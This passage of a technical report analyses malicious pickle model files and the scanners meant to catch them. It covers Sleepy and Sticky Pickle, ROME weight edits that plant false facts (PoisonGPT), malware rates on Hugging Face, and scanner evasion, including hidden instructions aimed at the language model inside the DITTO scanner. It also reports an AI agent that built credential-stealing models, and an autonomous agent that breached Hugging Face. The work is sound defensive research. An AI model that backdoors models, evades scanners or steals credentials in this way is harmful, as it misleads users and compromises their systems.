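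Output checks are much less effective against the false medical advice, because the answer is a normal-looking sentence that contains no link, script or stolen text. A filter would have to detect that the claim is false.

### How far the stealth claims hold

Trail of Bits makes three claims about the attack, each correct in a limited sense: it leaves no trace on disk, a static comparison cannot detect the change, and an attacker can make the payload activate only under chosen conditions.

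The payload changes the model inside the Python process and doesn't have to write any files, but the malicious pickle is on disk and contains the opcodes that call the payload. Hugging Face's page for GPT-2 XL lists only three imports in the PyTorch file, the ones that any plain dictionary of weights needs. A copy with a Sleepy Pickle payload would need at least one more import to run the attacker's code, which would stand out in a checkpoint this simple.

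Evidence of an attack can be lost. The altered weights disappear from memory when the process ends, the user may have deleted the file by then, and the payload could overwrite the file that carried it. Saving a protected copy of every pickle file before loading it preserves this evidence. Small pickles that aren't models need to be copied too, since they can carry the same payload.

The attacker leaves the stored weights unchanged, so comparing them with the genuine weights shows no difference. But adding even one instruction to the file changes its *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so it won't match a trustworthy digest of the original. Comparing the weights in memory after loading with the released ones also exposes a weight edit.

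A memory comparison may also show what the attacker changed. Subtracting the released matrix from the edited one leaves *uv*ᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify layers edited with ROME. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) explains how to identify the subject of the edit. The vector depends on the subject's key, so an analyst can look for the closest match among the keys of candidate subjects. The paper presents this as an attack on edited models, but an investigator could use it to find which fact an attacker had changed. The method depends on the patch having ROME's structure, which an attacker need not use.

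Comparing weights cannot detect hooks, because hooks leave the weights unchanged on disk and in memory. To find hooks, a defender has to examine the functions in the running program.

Conditional activation is the hardest of the three properties to catch by testing. The payload in the GPT-2 XL demonstration checked the computer's time zone to determine whether to apply the patch, so a test in the wrong country would find nothing wrong. The firm's 2021 article had already suggested hostname, system language and IP address as conditions. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield, their tool for running models under observation, can miss a payload whose activation depends on an input, setting or time that the test does not reproduce.

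The condition does not hide the payload from a tool that reads the file without running it, because the file contains the payload's instructions whatever the time zone. It also does not hide the altered weights on the computers the attacker is targeting, where they are in memory. Comparing weights is therefore more useful on the machines that serve users than on a test machine, which may never meet the condition.

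### Sticky Pickle: surviving a new save

People often fine-tune a downloaded model and save the result as a new file. Altered weights can survive this, because saving writes out the numbers currently in memory, including the edited matrix. The false fact can therefore pass into the new file unless further training happens to remove it. Trail of Bits says that fine-tuning and saving a new file would probably make a Sleepy Pickle attack ineffective, since the attacker doesn't control that file. This is reasonable for hooks, because saving a model's weights does not save replaced functions, but it is less convincing for altered weights.

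In the Sticky Pickle attack, the payload stays active in the Python process and adds itself to the pickle files that the process later saves. It also disguises its code inside the file, and the disguise can differ between copies without changing what the payload does.

An organisation that finds one infected file therefore has to trace every pickle the same process produced. These files may look more trustworthy than the original, since a colleague made them in good faith and may have signed them. The signature would be valid, and the digest would match the infected file. The safest recovery is to return to a verified copy of the original release and repeat the fine-tuning in a clean environment.

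Changing the disguise also defeats searches for the exact bytes of a known payload. The pickle program must still import and call something to start the disguised code, and a scanner can look for that. Trail of Bits cautions that harmless pickle files can also contain this starting sequence, so its presence alone doesn't prove an attack. This ambiguity matters most for files that store whole Python objects, because a plain checkpoint of weights doesn't need such a call.

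Saving the model as safetensors prevents the code from spreading, because the format has no place for it. Brauchler suggests that organisations that insist on using pickled models convert them inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with few resources. He calls this a "Band-Aid" because the weights may still contain a backdoor. If a Sleepy Pickle payload activates during the conversion, the safetensors file will permanently contain the altered weights, and a scanner will find no code to connect them with an attack. If the payload's activation condition isn't met in the sandbox, the converted file will hold the genuine weights. Either way, the user can compare the converted weights with a trusted release, if one exists.

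Trail of Bits' advice on scanning is somewhat inconsistent. Its first article calls scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a dedicated attacker, but its second recommends scanning with Fickling when a user cannot avoid pickle. Both recommend safer file formats as the first choice.

### Publishing altered weights instead

An attacker can also edit the weights before publishing the model, without a payload. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly disclosed the experiment.

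The benchmark result is weaker evidence of stealth than it may seem, because a test of toxic language has little to do with the history of spaceflight. Meng and colleagues took more relevant measurements. When they edited GPT-J with ROME, the rate at which it favored true answers about related subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Testers might notice a change of that size if they knew which topic to examine, but otherwise they would have to ask about the moon landing by chance.

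The table compares this approach with the two forms of Sleepy Pickle.

| Check or precaution | Weights swapped during loading | Functions hooked during loading | Weights altered before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the file for code | Can find the payload | Can find the payload | Finds nothing |
| Compare the stored weights with a trusted release | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds the change |
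| Compare the weights in memory with a trusted release | Finds the change if the payload has activated | Finds nothing | Finds the change |
| Accept only safetensors files | Blocks the payload | Blocks the payload | Has no effect |
| Question the model on a test computer | Can miss a conditional payload | Can miss a secret trigger word | Works only with the right question |

Trail of Bits considers Sleepy Pickle stealthier than distributing a directly malicious model, which exposes its behaviour to anyone who downloads it. This is true for malicious code in a public repository, but the advantage is smaller for altered weights, since nobody can see a false fact by looking at millions of numbers, and PoisonGPT contained no suspicious code. Distributing altered weights directly also works when the victim refuses pickle files.

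Load-time swaps have a clearer advantage when a trusted copy of the model exists, because the stored weights still match it. The attacker can also restrict the change to particular organisations. If the payload arrives in a pickle file separate from the model, though, the attacker must know in advance which model the victim will load. A ROME patch depends on the exact weights, so a patch for the public release may not work properly on a version the victim has fine-tuned.

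If a model is supposedly new, there may be no trusted copy to compare it with. The attacker can then publish altered weights in any format and has much less reason to risk including code.

### No documented use against real users

No one has publicly documented an attacker using Sleepy Pickle or Sticky Pickle outside a demonstration. The malicious models that researchers have described in detail mostly attack the computer that loads them, not the model's weights. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports around 100 models with harmful payloads and examines one that opened a reverse shell. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reports two more models with reverse shells, which the security firm ReversingLabs discovered. Of 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in 2026, 30 ran unwanted programs or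 scripts, 14 opened connections associated with remote control, and some did both.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried a weight swap. Ali and Case classify harmful behaviour into eight kinds, including data theft, ransomware and remote control, none of which is a change to the model's own weights. ModelShield detects these behaviours from a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. A payload can rewrite numbers already in the program's memory without making a suspicious request. In a test on 84 malicious files, the tool missed 23 payloads that ran successfully but did nothing harmful at the system level, 16 of which only printed text. It would probably miss a weight swap for the same reason.

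Scanners that read the file could still flag the code that swaps the weights, whatever its purpose. Some research on scanners considers more than stolen files and remote shells. Qin and colleagues, for example, include changes to security-sensitive data in memory among the attacker's aims. But a file sent privately to one company may never reach a scanner.

Victims are also unlikely to report a weight swap. A user who receives one piece of false medical advice from a language model, for example, will probably take it for an ordinary model error. A reverse shell, by contrast, may show up as an unexpected network connection, which a security team knows how to investigate.

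## Estimating how likely a malicious file is

To judge the risk of loading a model, a user needs to know how often repositories contain pickle files and how often those files are malicious. Researchers have measured both on Hugging Face, but their figures differ widely, partly because they counted different sets of models.

### How many repositories still contain pickle files

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats ten times over about two years in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last count, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories, and 44.9% of them contained pickle files. About 21% offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories. Repositories with pickle files received about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of these repositories also had a safetensors version, because publishers often keep the old pickle file after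 converting a model. Their users avoid pickle only if their software loads the safer copy.

Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, with pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so these two figures do not show that the share fell from 44.9% to 9.3% in about a year. Old pickle files stay online when publishers move to safetensors for new models. As a rough illustration, if every repository in the March 2025 count stayed popular and kept its files, adding the 10,023 new repositories would lower the share with pickle files to about 32%.

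The two teams also identified pickle files differently, but this probably matters less. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues also checked the files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, which removed only 580 of 10,125 suspected pickle files. For a popular model published in the past year, 9.3% is the better estimate, and an older model is much more likely to come with a pickle file. Neither study covers the many repositories with few downloads.

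Most pickle files are harmless. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files in Qin and colleagues' sample, and labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues counted the "unsafe" files as benign when they tested other scanners on them, so even that label does not prove that a file is malicious.

### How many malicious files the scans have found

The most recent counts come from Ali and Case, who used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

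*Models Are Codes* (2024) describes an earlier tool, MalHug, which found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. It also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets.

| Scan | Models scanned | Malicious models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, Hugging Face, published 2024 | More than 705,000 | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| ModelShield, Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | About 1 in 2,600 |
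| ModelShield, ModelScope and Kaggle, spring 2026 | 40,000 | 0 | – |
| ModelShield, Hugging Face, to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | About 1 in 2,100 |

The 2026 rate is more than three times the MalHug rate, but this doesn't show that attacks became more common, because MalHug looked for suspicious code inside files, while ModelShield runs the models and counts those that do something harmful.

ModelShield probably undercounts malicious models, because it misses payloads that fail to run in its test environment. Ali and Case ran several other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything those scanners flagged. They confirmed eight malicious models, and ModelShield had caught five of them. If it caught the same share across the whole spring scan, the 105,000 models on Hugging Face would have included about 66 malicious ones, or 1 in 1,600.

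### Most of the malicious files were tests

Ali and Case classify only four of the 146 models as real-world malware, two from each period. Their paper lists the first 41 by name, including two of the real attacks. Of the other 39, 36 have "test", "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution) in their names, which suggests why so few count as real-world malware. Many of the names also include the scanner that the file was meant to get past. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41, and 35 of the 41 had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

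JFrog reported a similar pattern in 2024. Most of the payloads it saw came from researchers or from people seeking bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac.

It is sometimes unclear whether the person who made a malicious file meant harm. The reverse shell that JFrog examined connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers had made it. A nearly identical model connected to a server in a data centre, and the model's page told people not to download it. But users reported another model from the same account as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that it had claimed victims. JFrog connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to the attacker's server, but the connection ended after a day and no commands were sent. Even if its maker meant no harm, running such a file gives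 a stranger control of the computer.

Counting only real malware, ModelShield found four cases among about 329,000 models on Hugging Face, or roughly 1 in 82,000. With so few cases, a standard statistical calculation gives a plausible range for the true rate of about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300,000. The absence of malicious models on ModelScope and Kaggle is weak evidence that those hubs are safer from real attacks, because at Hugging Face's rate, 40,000 models would contain only about half a case.

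The risk is higher for a pickle file than for a model chosen at random. All of the first 41 malicious models used pickle or a format built on it. If the other malicious models did too, and if 9.3% of the scanned repositories contained pickle files, about 1 in 7,700 repositories with pickle files would contain real malware. With the older share of 44.9%, the rate would be about 1 in 37,000. Both estimates are rough because the shares come from popular repositories, while ModelShield scanned new uploads of every kind.

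Popular models from their original publishers are much safer than these rates suggest. The 41 models had 424 downloads in total, while repositories with pickle files received about 2.1 billion in one month of 2025. The known danger is mostly in unfamiliar uploads from new or little-known accounts.

### What real attacks looked like

The reverse shell mentioned earlier, which had 108 downloads in three days, was in a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. Such a model needs about 300 MB of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kB, so anyone who compared the sizes would have had good reason not to load it. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days of Ali and Case's report.

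Their second case imitated a small add-on for fine-tuning an existing model. It collected details about the computer, read the list of user accounts and sent the results to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but the repository was still online in September 2026. JFrog explains that Hugging Face marks such files as unsafe but doesn't block downloads.

A third model, disguised as a version of the small language model MiniLM, had been downloaded 126 times when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload. Automated tools may have made some of these downloads, and not every downloaded file is loaded, so the number of victims is unknown. A quick response by the hub can still come too late for some users.

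In November 2026, JFrog described a campaign in which an AI agent built and tested malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent ran on ARTEX, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* describes as an open-source framework for automated penetration testing. The agent's first model was a fake version of Llama 3.2 with no real weights. It contained the same payload in two pickle files and in Python files that `trust_remote_code` would run. The payload collected passwords and access keys from the computer it ran on and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

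Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine. It published the agent's API key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned what had built the payload. Five hours later, the same account published a model that had no weight files and relied on repository code instead. A pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

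Counts of malicious pickle files leave out attacks that use only repository code. In one case, reported by The Hacker News (2026), a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. Its page nearly copied the original and told users to run a script, which downloaded a program that steals data from Windows computers. Users who followed the instructions ran the attacker's code without loading a model.

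The attackers in these cases wanted control of a computer, information about it, or credentials such as passwords and access keys. *Models Are Codes* reports the same aims for the models that MalHug found. Stolen credentials keep working after the victim deletes the model, so anyone who has loaded such a file should replace every credential that the program could read.

### Why the counts do not settle how common weight swaps are

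None of these reports describes a payload that altered a model's weights, but the scans mostly looked for other things. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs a dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command. A weight swap would not meet this definition, and ModelShield would probably miss it too.

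A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of uploaded models that contain a weight swap, *d* the probability that a scan recognises one, and *n* the number of models scanned. The expected number of finds is *n* × *r* × *d*. When the expected number is 3, the chance of finding none is about 5%. Finding none among 329,164 models therefore makes it unlikely that *r* × *d* is greater than 3/329,164, or about 1 in 110,000. The limit on *r* itself depends on *d*:

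| Chance that the scan recognises a weight swap (*d*) | Highest plausible share of models with one (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 in 110,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 0% | No limit |

None of these studies measured *d* for weight swaps. If it is 1%, the scans are consistent with weight swaps being anywhere from nonexistent to about twice as common as all the malicious models that ModelShield found. Researchers could estimate *d* by adding harmless weight swaps to a collection of ordinary models and counting how many of the swaps each tool flags.

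Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models with several scanners provides slightly better evidence, because those scanners read the file and can flag code that swaps weights. They report no weight swap among the eight malicious models they confirmed. However, even a perfect search that found no swaps in 10,000 models would still leave rates up to about 1 in 3,300 plausible.

These counts don't include some other kinds of attack. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports that a search of 3.27 million public repositories found five malicious ones, including some with a Windows trojan hidden in a GGUF file.

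An attacker who broke into the hub could alter models that users already trust. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports a July intrusion into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face said afterward that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

All these rates come from public hubs, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a pickle file that arrives by email or from a shared drive.

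## Scanning a file before loading it

A scanner automates the manual inspection described earlier. It doesn't execute the file, so a payload can't harm the computer during the scan. The common tools typically take a few seconds or less per model. Users need to know how often a scanner misses malicious files and how often it flags harmless ones.

### From file to verdict

Most scanners first look for pickle streams in the file, opening a ZIP archive if necessary. They then read each stream's opcodes to find every callable it would import, and compare those names with a list. Scanners that use a *denylist* flag any import listed as known to be dangerous, such as a function that runs system commands, while those that use an *allowlist* flag any import not listed as known to be harmless.

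In the small file with the added `print` call, both kinds of scanner find one stream and one import, `builtins print`. If `print` is on neither list, the denylist scanner passes the file and the allowlist scanner flags it. Passing it is the better result here because the call is harmless, but the denylist scanner would also pass a dangerous function that its maintainers had overlooked.

The table compares four free scanners. The timings come from Ali and Case, who ran all four on the same computers.

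| Scanner | What it compares imports with | Callable on no list | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | Reports it and leaves the judgement to the user | 0.07 s |
| ModelScan | Denylist | Ignores it | 2.33 s |
| Fickling | Short allowlist | Raises an alarm | 0.06 s |
| ModelAudit | Denylist, plus patterns of known flaws | Ignores it unless a pattern matches | 2.45 s |

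PickleScan and Fickling inspect pickle files, while ModelScan and ModelAudit also inspect other formats, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling's allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in callables, such as `set` and `bool`, although most real models also need functions from machine-learning libraries.

### What Hugging Face shows its users

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the publisher changes something (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). It scans pickle files with PickleScan and displays the list of imports beside each file (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). The hub also shows results from two security firms, JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, because code inside a model file is not always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog). Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, also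 checks Keras files (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian).

A pickle file's label depends on how its imports compare with PickleScan's allowlist and denylist. The file is "safe" if every import the scanner found is on the allowlist, "unsafe" if at least one is on the denylist, and "caution" otherwise. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, criticise the "caution" label because it leaves the decision to users, who often lack the expertise to make it.

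Hugging Face doesn't promise that the labels are right. In a forum thread called *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher disputes an "unsafe" warning on its own models, and a reply quotes the hub's disclaimer that its lists are a best effort and "not 100% foolproof".

Some files have no label, which can mean that a scan is pending or has failed. Qin and colleagues found no valid scan result for 685 of the 9,544 pickle files in their sample, or about 7%. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that two other sites, ModelScope and GitHub, had no scanner for model files.

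### Two tests of accuracy

Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 336 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall, a loader that restricts what a pickle file may call. Of these, 252 were benign and 84 were labelled malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
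| Fickling | 2 | 252 |

The 16 false alarms from PickleScan and from ModelScan all occurred because both tools have `getattr` on their denylists, although legitimate models use it too. ModelAudit caught the most malicious files but flagged more than a third of the benign ones, partly because it mistook the names of some model parameters for dangerous functions.

Qin and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files and used it to compare their own tool, DITTO, with three existing scanners. DITTO examines both what a file imports and how it uses those imports.

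| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Malicious files missed | Benign files wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 |
| ModelScan | 833 | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 |

The *F1 score* combines misses and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1. It is twice the number of malicious files caught, divided by that amount plus the misses and false alarms. ModelScan's rates correspond to 76 malicious files caught, 7 missed and 37 benign files flagged, so its score is 152 / (152 + 7 + 37), or 0.776. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could scan, but its score is half of ModelScan's because of its false alarms.

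Many of those false alarms came from 706 benign files in popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe" and had no result for the others. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25%).

### Why the same tool gets different scores

Fickling caught 2 of 84 malicious files in one test and nearly all of them in the other. Different files can't explain the gap, because Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes the same 336 files from the PickleBall collection. They relabeled one as harmless, and Ali and Case also concluded that it contained no payload.

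Ali and Case explain that Fickling could not parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some opcodes. The result therefore depends on whether the tester, or the version of the tool, first extracts the pickle program from the checkpoint. In Qin and colleagues' test, Fickling finished scanning 98.9% of the files. It also did better in Ali and Case's later tests, catching 33 of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face. The score of 2 out of 84 is therefore a poor measure of Fickling's rules, but it does show the risk of running the tool on an archive it can't open.

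PickleScan's false alarm counts differ for another reason. Ali and Case count 16 among the 252 benign PickleBall files, whereas Qin and colleagues' figures imply about 95 among nearly the same files. The two teams seem to have treated unknown imports differently. Qin and colleagues credit PickleScan with catching an attack because it reported an unknown import, but Ali and Case count a file as missed if its callables are not on PickleScan's list of dangerous ones. So an import that Hugging Face would label "caution" counted as an alarm in one test but not in the other.

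The teams also handled failed scans differently. Qin and colleagues calculate each tool's error rates only from the files it could scan, so ModelScan's 8.4% miss rate leaves out about nine malicious files that it could not scan. If those count as misses, ModelScan caught 76 of 92 malicious files, or 83%.

The choice of benign files matters just as much. Pradhan and colleagues found no false alarms from PickleScan or ModelScan on 3,000 benign models, but they had selected models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed. Those scanners include PickleScan, so it was almost certain to raise few false alarms in this test.

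### Why most alarms are false

Malicious files are rare, so even a scanner with a modest error rate raises far more false alarms than correct ones. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, the existing scanners together flagged 565, including the 8 malicious ones, so about 1.4% of the alarms were correct.

The other 557 alarms came from 9,992 harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. That rate would be tolerable if half the models were malicious, but only 8 in 10,000 were. At that proportion, even if a scanner catches every malicious model, most of its alarms will be false once it flags more than 8 harmless models, a rate of 0.08%.

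The same arithmetic applies to Qin and colleagues' benchmark, in which nearly 9% of the files are malicious. The table shows how many of each tool's alarms would be correct if its error rates stayed the same but only 8 in 10,000 files were malicious.

| Scanner | Alarms that were right in the benchmark | Alarms that would be right at 8 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 93% | 10% |
| ModelScan | 67% | 1.5% |
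| PickleScan | 24% | 0.3% |
| Fickling | 8% | 0.08% |

DITTO's alarms would still be about seven times as likely to be right as ModelScan's, but nine in ten would be false. An F1 score of 0.966 is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a hub or a company would have to handle.

False alarms can also cause what Liu and colleagues call a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see so many needless warnings that they stop reading the list of imports. An attack can then succeed even if the scanner detects it.

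### How malicious files get past a scanner

The simplest gap is a dangerous callable that is missing from the denylist. Well-known functions for running commands are easy to list, but many ordinary library functions pass their arguments to one of them. Liu and colleagues used program analysis and a language model to search Python's standard library and three popular packages for such functions, and confirmed 133 that an attacker could use. They tested these functions on PickleScan, ModelScan and the two scanning services that Hugging Face displayed at the time. Protect AI's service did best but missed 89%, while the other three missed nearly all.

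A scanner can also fail to find the pickle stream. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes through which five machine-learning libraries reach a stream, many of them involving compressed files or archives inside other archives. They put the same well-known dangerous function in each test file, so any scanner that found the stream should have recognised the function. On 19 of the routes, none of the four scanners caught the payload.

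Sometimes the scanner finds the stream, but its parser works differently from the library's loader. It may stop with an error on a slightly damaged file that the library can still load. Liu and colleagues found nine such errors, seven of which defeated all four scanners. Six came from Python's standard code for reading ZIP files, which the scanners use but PyTorch does not. A program that loads every file that doesn't trigger an alarm will accept such a file, so an automated check should reject any file whose scan did not finish.

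The hardest gap to close is in handling instructions whose meaning depends on something that happened earlier. For example, extension opcodes rely on a registry that the same pickle program can change. Qin and colleagues made two harmless test files that did this. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing, and Fickling crashed. PickleScan flagged the files because they touched the registry, but it did not identify which function they would call.

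An attack can also rely on code outside the file. In Pradhan and colleagues' most effective attack, the victim installs a package that replaces a trusted Python module with an altered copy. The pickle file then imports only a name that is on the allowlist, but on that computer the name refers to the attacker's code. The other two attacks call functions in a little-known package or in an extra file that the victim downloads with the model. The researchers made 1,000 models for each attack, and PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000. They also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, where PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious because of their unknown imports, but none of the hub's scanners flagged the altered module.

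All three attacks depend on the victim following an instruction to install or download something else. Pradhan and colleagues found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face had the usual file listing packages to install. A request to install an unfamiliar package is therefore unusual enough to deserve a separate check.

### What the vendors fixed

Scanners improve quickly against published attacks. PickleScan once read only the first pickle program in a file, so an attacker could hide the payload in a later one. Its developers have since fixed this. In a test by Pradhan and colleagues, PickleScan caught all five samples of this attack and ModelScan caught none.

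Newer versions of PickleScan also caught more of Liu and colleagues' functions. The version in the original test missed nearly all of them, and a newer one caught 7 of 57 published samples in Pradhan and colleagues' test. Ali and Case found that an even newer version caught 11 of 15 cases, although those 15 included several of the best-known dangerous functions. Fickling caught all 15 because its allowlist works even if no one has discovered that a function is dangerous.

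Evasion through packaging has been harder to fix. Ali and Case tested ten ways of wrapping or encoding a pickle payload, mostly taken from Liu and colleagues. ModelAudit caught five, PickleScan and Fickling three each, and ModelScan two.

Not all developers of the loading libraries regarded these routes as faults. Keras closed one in version 3.9.0, but the developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, called a similar one an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit and postponed work on another for a year because NVIDIA was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". A scanner that doesn't cover these routes will therefore keep missing files that the libraries are designed to load. Protect AI updated its online scanner after some of the reports.

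Reducing false alarms can also reduce detections. Fickling flagged all 3,000 of Pradhan and colleagues' malicious models, but also 2,834 of 3,000 benign ones. When the researchers added PyTorch's permitted functions to its allowlist, false alarms fell to 2,374, but Fickling missed all 1,000 malicious models that relied on an altered module. It had caught them before only because it flagged nearly every model. The researchers then added a check that Python's own modules come from Python's installation folder, and Fickling caught all 1,000 again with no new false alarms.

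### Following the program and judging the context

DITTO tries to close several of these gaps together. It works in four steps:

1. It calls the loading function that the user would normally use, such as PyTorch's, and intercepts each pickle stream just before Python would execute it. The library itself opens the archives, so DITTO finds the same streams as the real loader.
2. It simulates the pickle machine, with its stack and memo. Wherever the program would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack.
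3. It discards routine steps and keeps those that involve callables outside PyTorch's own allowlist, along with every earlier step they depend on.
4. A language model reads what is left and judges whether each callable is helping to rebuild a model or doing something else.

An unlisted callable only triggers a closer look, so the same function can lead to different verdicts. All three existing scanners flagged a YOLO11 image-recognition model because it uses `getattr`. DITTO found that the file used `getattr` only to fetch one of the model's own methods, and passed it. In a malicious file with 258 recorded steps, DITTO kept two, in which the program passed a string of code to Python's `eval`, and the language model marked the file as malicious.

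Discarding the routine steps cut the average amount of text for the language model by 89%. It also reduced false alarms, which rose from 7 to 50 when Qin and colleagues kept those steps in.

DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model it uses. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed no malicious files and raised about seven false alarms per run. GPT-4.1-nano raised three but missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did nothing harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no mistakes. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms over three runs, its own reasoning had described the file as harmless. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model in the payload. DITTO caught the one attempt of this kind that Qin and colleagues describe, but they accept that a more careful one might succeed.

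The F1 score of 0.966 probably overstates DITTO's performance somewhat. Nine of the 92 malicious files use the packaging and registry attacks that DITTO was designed to handle, and nobody outside the team has published a test of it. DITTO also assumes that the user's computer and libraries are genuine, so it offers no obvious protection against Pradhan and colleagues' altered module.

It is also unclear whether scanning would catch a weight swap. Qin and colleagues list command execution, network connections, file manipulation and data theft among the attacks in their benchmark, but not changes to a model's weights. Their instructions tell the language model that a benign file only loads a model's structure and weights, and a payload that edits weights could resemble that. If the payload passes a whole program to `exec`, DITTO should still detect the call.

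### Why Trail of Bits both dismissed and recommended scanning

The firm's warning that scanning is ineffective and its later advice to scan can both be right, because they concern different attackers.

The warning is about dedicated attackers, who test their files against the public scanners first. Liu and colleagues' results represent that situation fairly, since even the best scanner caught only 11% of the functions they had newly identified. Most attackers take less trouble. Of the 41 malicious models Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, ModelAudit caught 93%, Fickling 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. These rates may be too high, since the 41 exclude anything Ali and Case's own tool missed, but they show that a scan catches many of the malicious files people upload.

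In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits wrote that people who download models from public sites have "little to no protection", despite the scanners' warning tags, and introduced its own scanner. This fits the firm's earlier advice. Scanning is worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches careless attacks, but a clean result is not a good enough reason to load a file from a stranger.

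### Reading a "safe", a "caution" and an "unsafe" result

An "unsafe" result means that the file imports something on the denylist. The user should not load the file until they know which callable triggered the result and why the model needs it. The result may well be a false alarm, as it was for all 21 "unsafe" files in Qin and colleagues' sample, most of which were YOLO models that used `getattr`. If the callable runs system commands or opens a network connection, its presence is much harder to explain, and the user should look for another copy of the model, preferably in safetensors format.

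A "caution" result means that the scanner does not recognise at least one import. This is common and usually harmless, but an attack that uses an unlisted function would normally get the same label. Liu and colleagues count such an attack as a successful evasion, while Pradhan and colleagues count it as a detection, so the label's value depends on whether the user investigates. The user should check that each import belongs to a library the model is supposed to need. Names alone can mislead, because many of the functions that Liu and colleagues found sound harmless. If the user can't account for an import, they should treat the file as unsafe.

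A "safe" result means that the scanner recognised every import it found as harmless. It doesn't cover streams that the scanner missed, Python files in the repository, packages that the model's page lists for users to install, or the weights themselves. If 1 in 1,250 files is malicious, a clean scan with ModelScan's error rates lowers the chance that a file is malicious to about 1 in 14,000. But a clean scan doesn't lower the chance at all if the attacker tested the file against the same scanner before uploading it.

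A user who gets the file from a mirror, a shared drive or a cache should scan that copy, or compare its digest with the one on the hub. If a file has no scan result, the user should treat it as unscanned, even if every other file in the repository has a "safe" label.

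## Restricting what the loader may call

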